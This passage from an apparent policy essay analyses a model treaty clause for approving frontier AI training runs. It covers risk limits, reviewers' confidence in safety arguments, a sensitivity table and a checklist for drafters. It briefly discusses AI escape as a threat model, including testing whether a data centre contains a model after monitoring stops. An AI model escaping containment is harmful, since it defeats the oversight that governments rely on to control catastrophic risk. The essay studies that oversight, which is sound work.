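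A security-driven member's decision depends on its rival, even when the risk stays at one in 20,000. Scher and colleagues thought that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the member's intelligence service reports a similar gap, and the rival is outside the treaty, the member approves. If the gap is two years, the member has time to ask for a better safety case first. If the applicant is the rival's developer, the member would rather refuse.

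Under the clause, reviewers approve the run. They are just confident enough under sentence 3, because the risk is below one in 10,000 unless the argument is flawed. The total risk is about half the limit in sentence 4. Sentence 5 excludes the rival, and the council in sentence 8 has no role because reviewers have not refused. The precautionary member loses because it accepted a common limit 100 times looser than its own, so it needed to secure a stricter limit during the negotiations.

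The approval is fragile, though, because it depends on how the reviewers' estimates are combined. Suppose five reviewers had put the chance of a flaw at 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%. The median is 5%, but the average is 6.8%. Using the average would reduce their combined confidence to about 93% and lead to refusal.

### Changing one number at a time

| Change | Total yearly risk | Confidence that the risk is within one in 10,000 | Limit of one in a million | Error-cost rule | Model clause |
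|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | refuse | approve | approve |
| Claimed risk falls to one in a billion | 1 in 20,000 | 95% | refuse | approve | approve |
| Chance of a flaw falls to 0.1% | 2 in a million | 99.9% | refuse | approve | approve |
| Chance of a flaw rises to 6% | 1 in 16,000 | 94% | refuse | approve | refuse |
| Risk if flawed rises to one in 100 | 1 in 2,000 | 95% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

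The last two rows show why the clause needs both tests. In one, the application fails the confidence test because the chance of a flaw is 6%, although the total risk is within the limit. In the other, the risk in the flawed case is higher, and the application fails only the total-risk test.

Even cutting the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.1% would leave the total at twice the precautionary member's limit. Because the claimed risk already equals the limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be zero. The applicant would have to lower both numbers. For instance, a claimed risk of one in 10 million and a 0.05% chance of a flaw would give a total of about 0.6 in a million, which is below the limit.

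A second safety argument could help more than refining the first. If it also had a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%. The total risk would fall to about 3.5 in a million, assuming the risk is one in a million when at least one argument is sound.

The cost-benefit member can also change its verdict without any new evidence about the run. If it decided that a catastrophe would be 50,000 times as bad as the benefit is good, its threshold would fall to about one in 50,000, and it would refuse approval.

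### What more evidence could settle

Better evidence could narrow the disagreement about the chance of a flaw. A second team could repeat the calculations, and outside experts could search the data centre for connections that the applicant had missed. Reviewers who started at 1% and 20% might then move closer together. They could still hardly tell 5% from 6%, yet the verdict under the clause differs between the two. A drafter could soften this cutoff by letting reviewers add safeguards to a run that narrowly fails and then estimate the risk again.

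The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to investigate. Engineers could stop monitoring an existing model and see whether the data centre still contained it. They would learn something about the barriers, but not whether an escape by a more capable model would lead to 10,000 deaths.

Evidence about a rival could in principle satisfy the security-driven member, since the rival either has a similar project or doesn't. Such evidence would not help if the member's real aim was to hold back the applicant.

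The precautionary and cost-benefit members could agree to approve if new evidence brought the total down to one in a million or less, or to refuse if it rose above one in 5,000. A more accurate estimate between those figures would not reduce their disagreement. Research might change their views of how many people a catastrophe would kill or how useful the model would be, but it could not settle how much extra weight to give an irreversible disaster, or whether one country's benefits can justify a risk to another.

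### A checklist for a real draft

Singapore's proposed UN convention could eventually produce a real draft. The American restrictions of June 2026 show what can happen without a written standard. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member, complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to obtain approval, so the answer to every request would be "no". That was too pessimistic, since the shutdown of Fable 5 ended after 18 days, but the complaint about missing requirements was fair. A reader can put these questions to any draft:

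1. **Which tier?** Can reviewers place a planned model in a tier before it exists, and does the text tell them what to do if they are unsure?
2. **Who has to persuade whom?** If the applicant leaves out an important test, does the run go ahead?
3. **What is the limit?** Look for a probability, a harm and a period. Stelling and colleagues gave one developer's framework no credit for a quantitative risk tolerance because it referred only to "severe public safety risks".
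4. **Does the limit cover one run or all of them?** The model clause covers one, so 20 runs at its limit could add up to a yearly risk of about one in 500.
5. **How sure must reviewers be?** Does the text specify whose confidence counts and how to combine their estimates?
6. **What if the safety argument is wrong?** Must reviewers estimate the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, or do they simply accept the applicant's figure?
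7. **What may reviewers count?** If benefits or rivals matter, who has to prove them? If only added risk matters, added to what?
8. **What happens if nobody agrees?** Find out whether the run starts, waits or goes to a vote, and which members would gain from a deadlock.
9. **Who can challenge the decision?** The model clause doesn't answer this. A real draft should specify who may see the evidence, how closely a tribunal may examine it and whether the run stops in the meantime.
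10. **Does the text decide a case?** Give two delegations the same invented application and ask each to apply the draft separately. If they reach different verdicts, ask which sentence they read differently.
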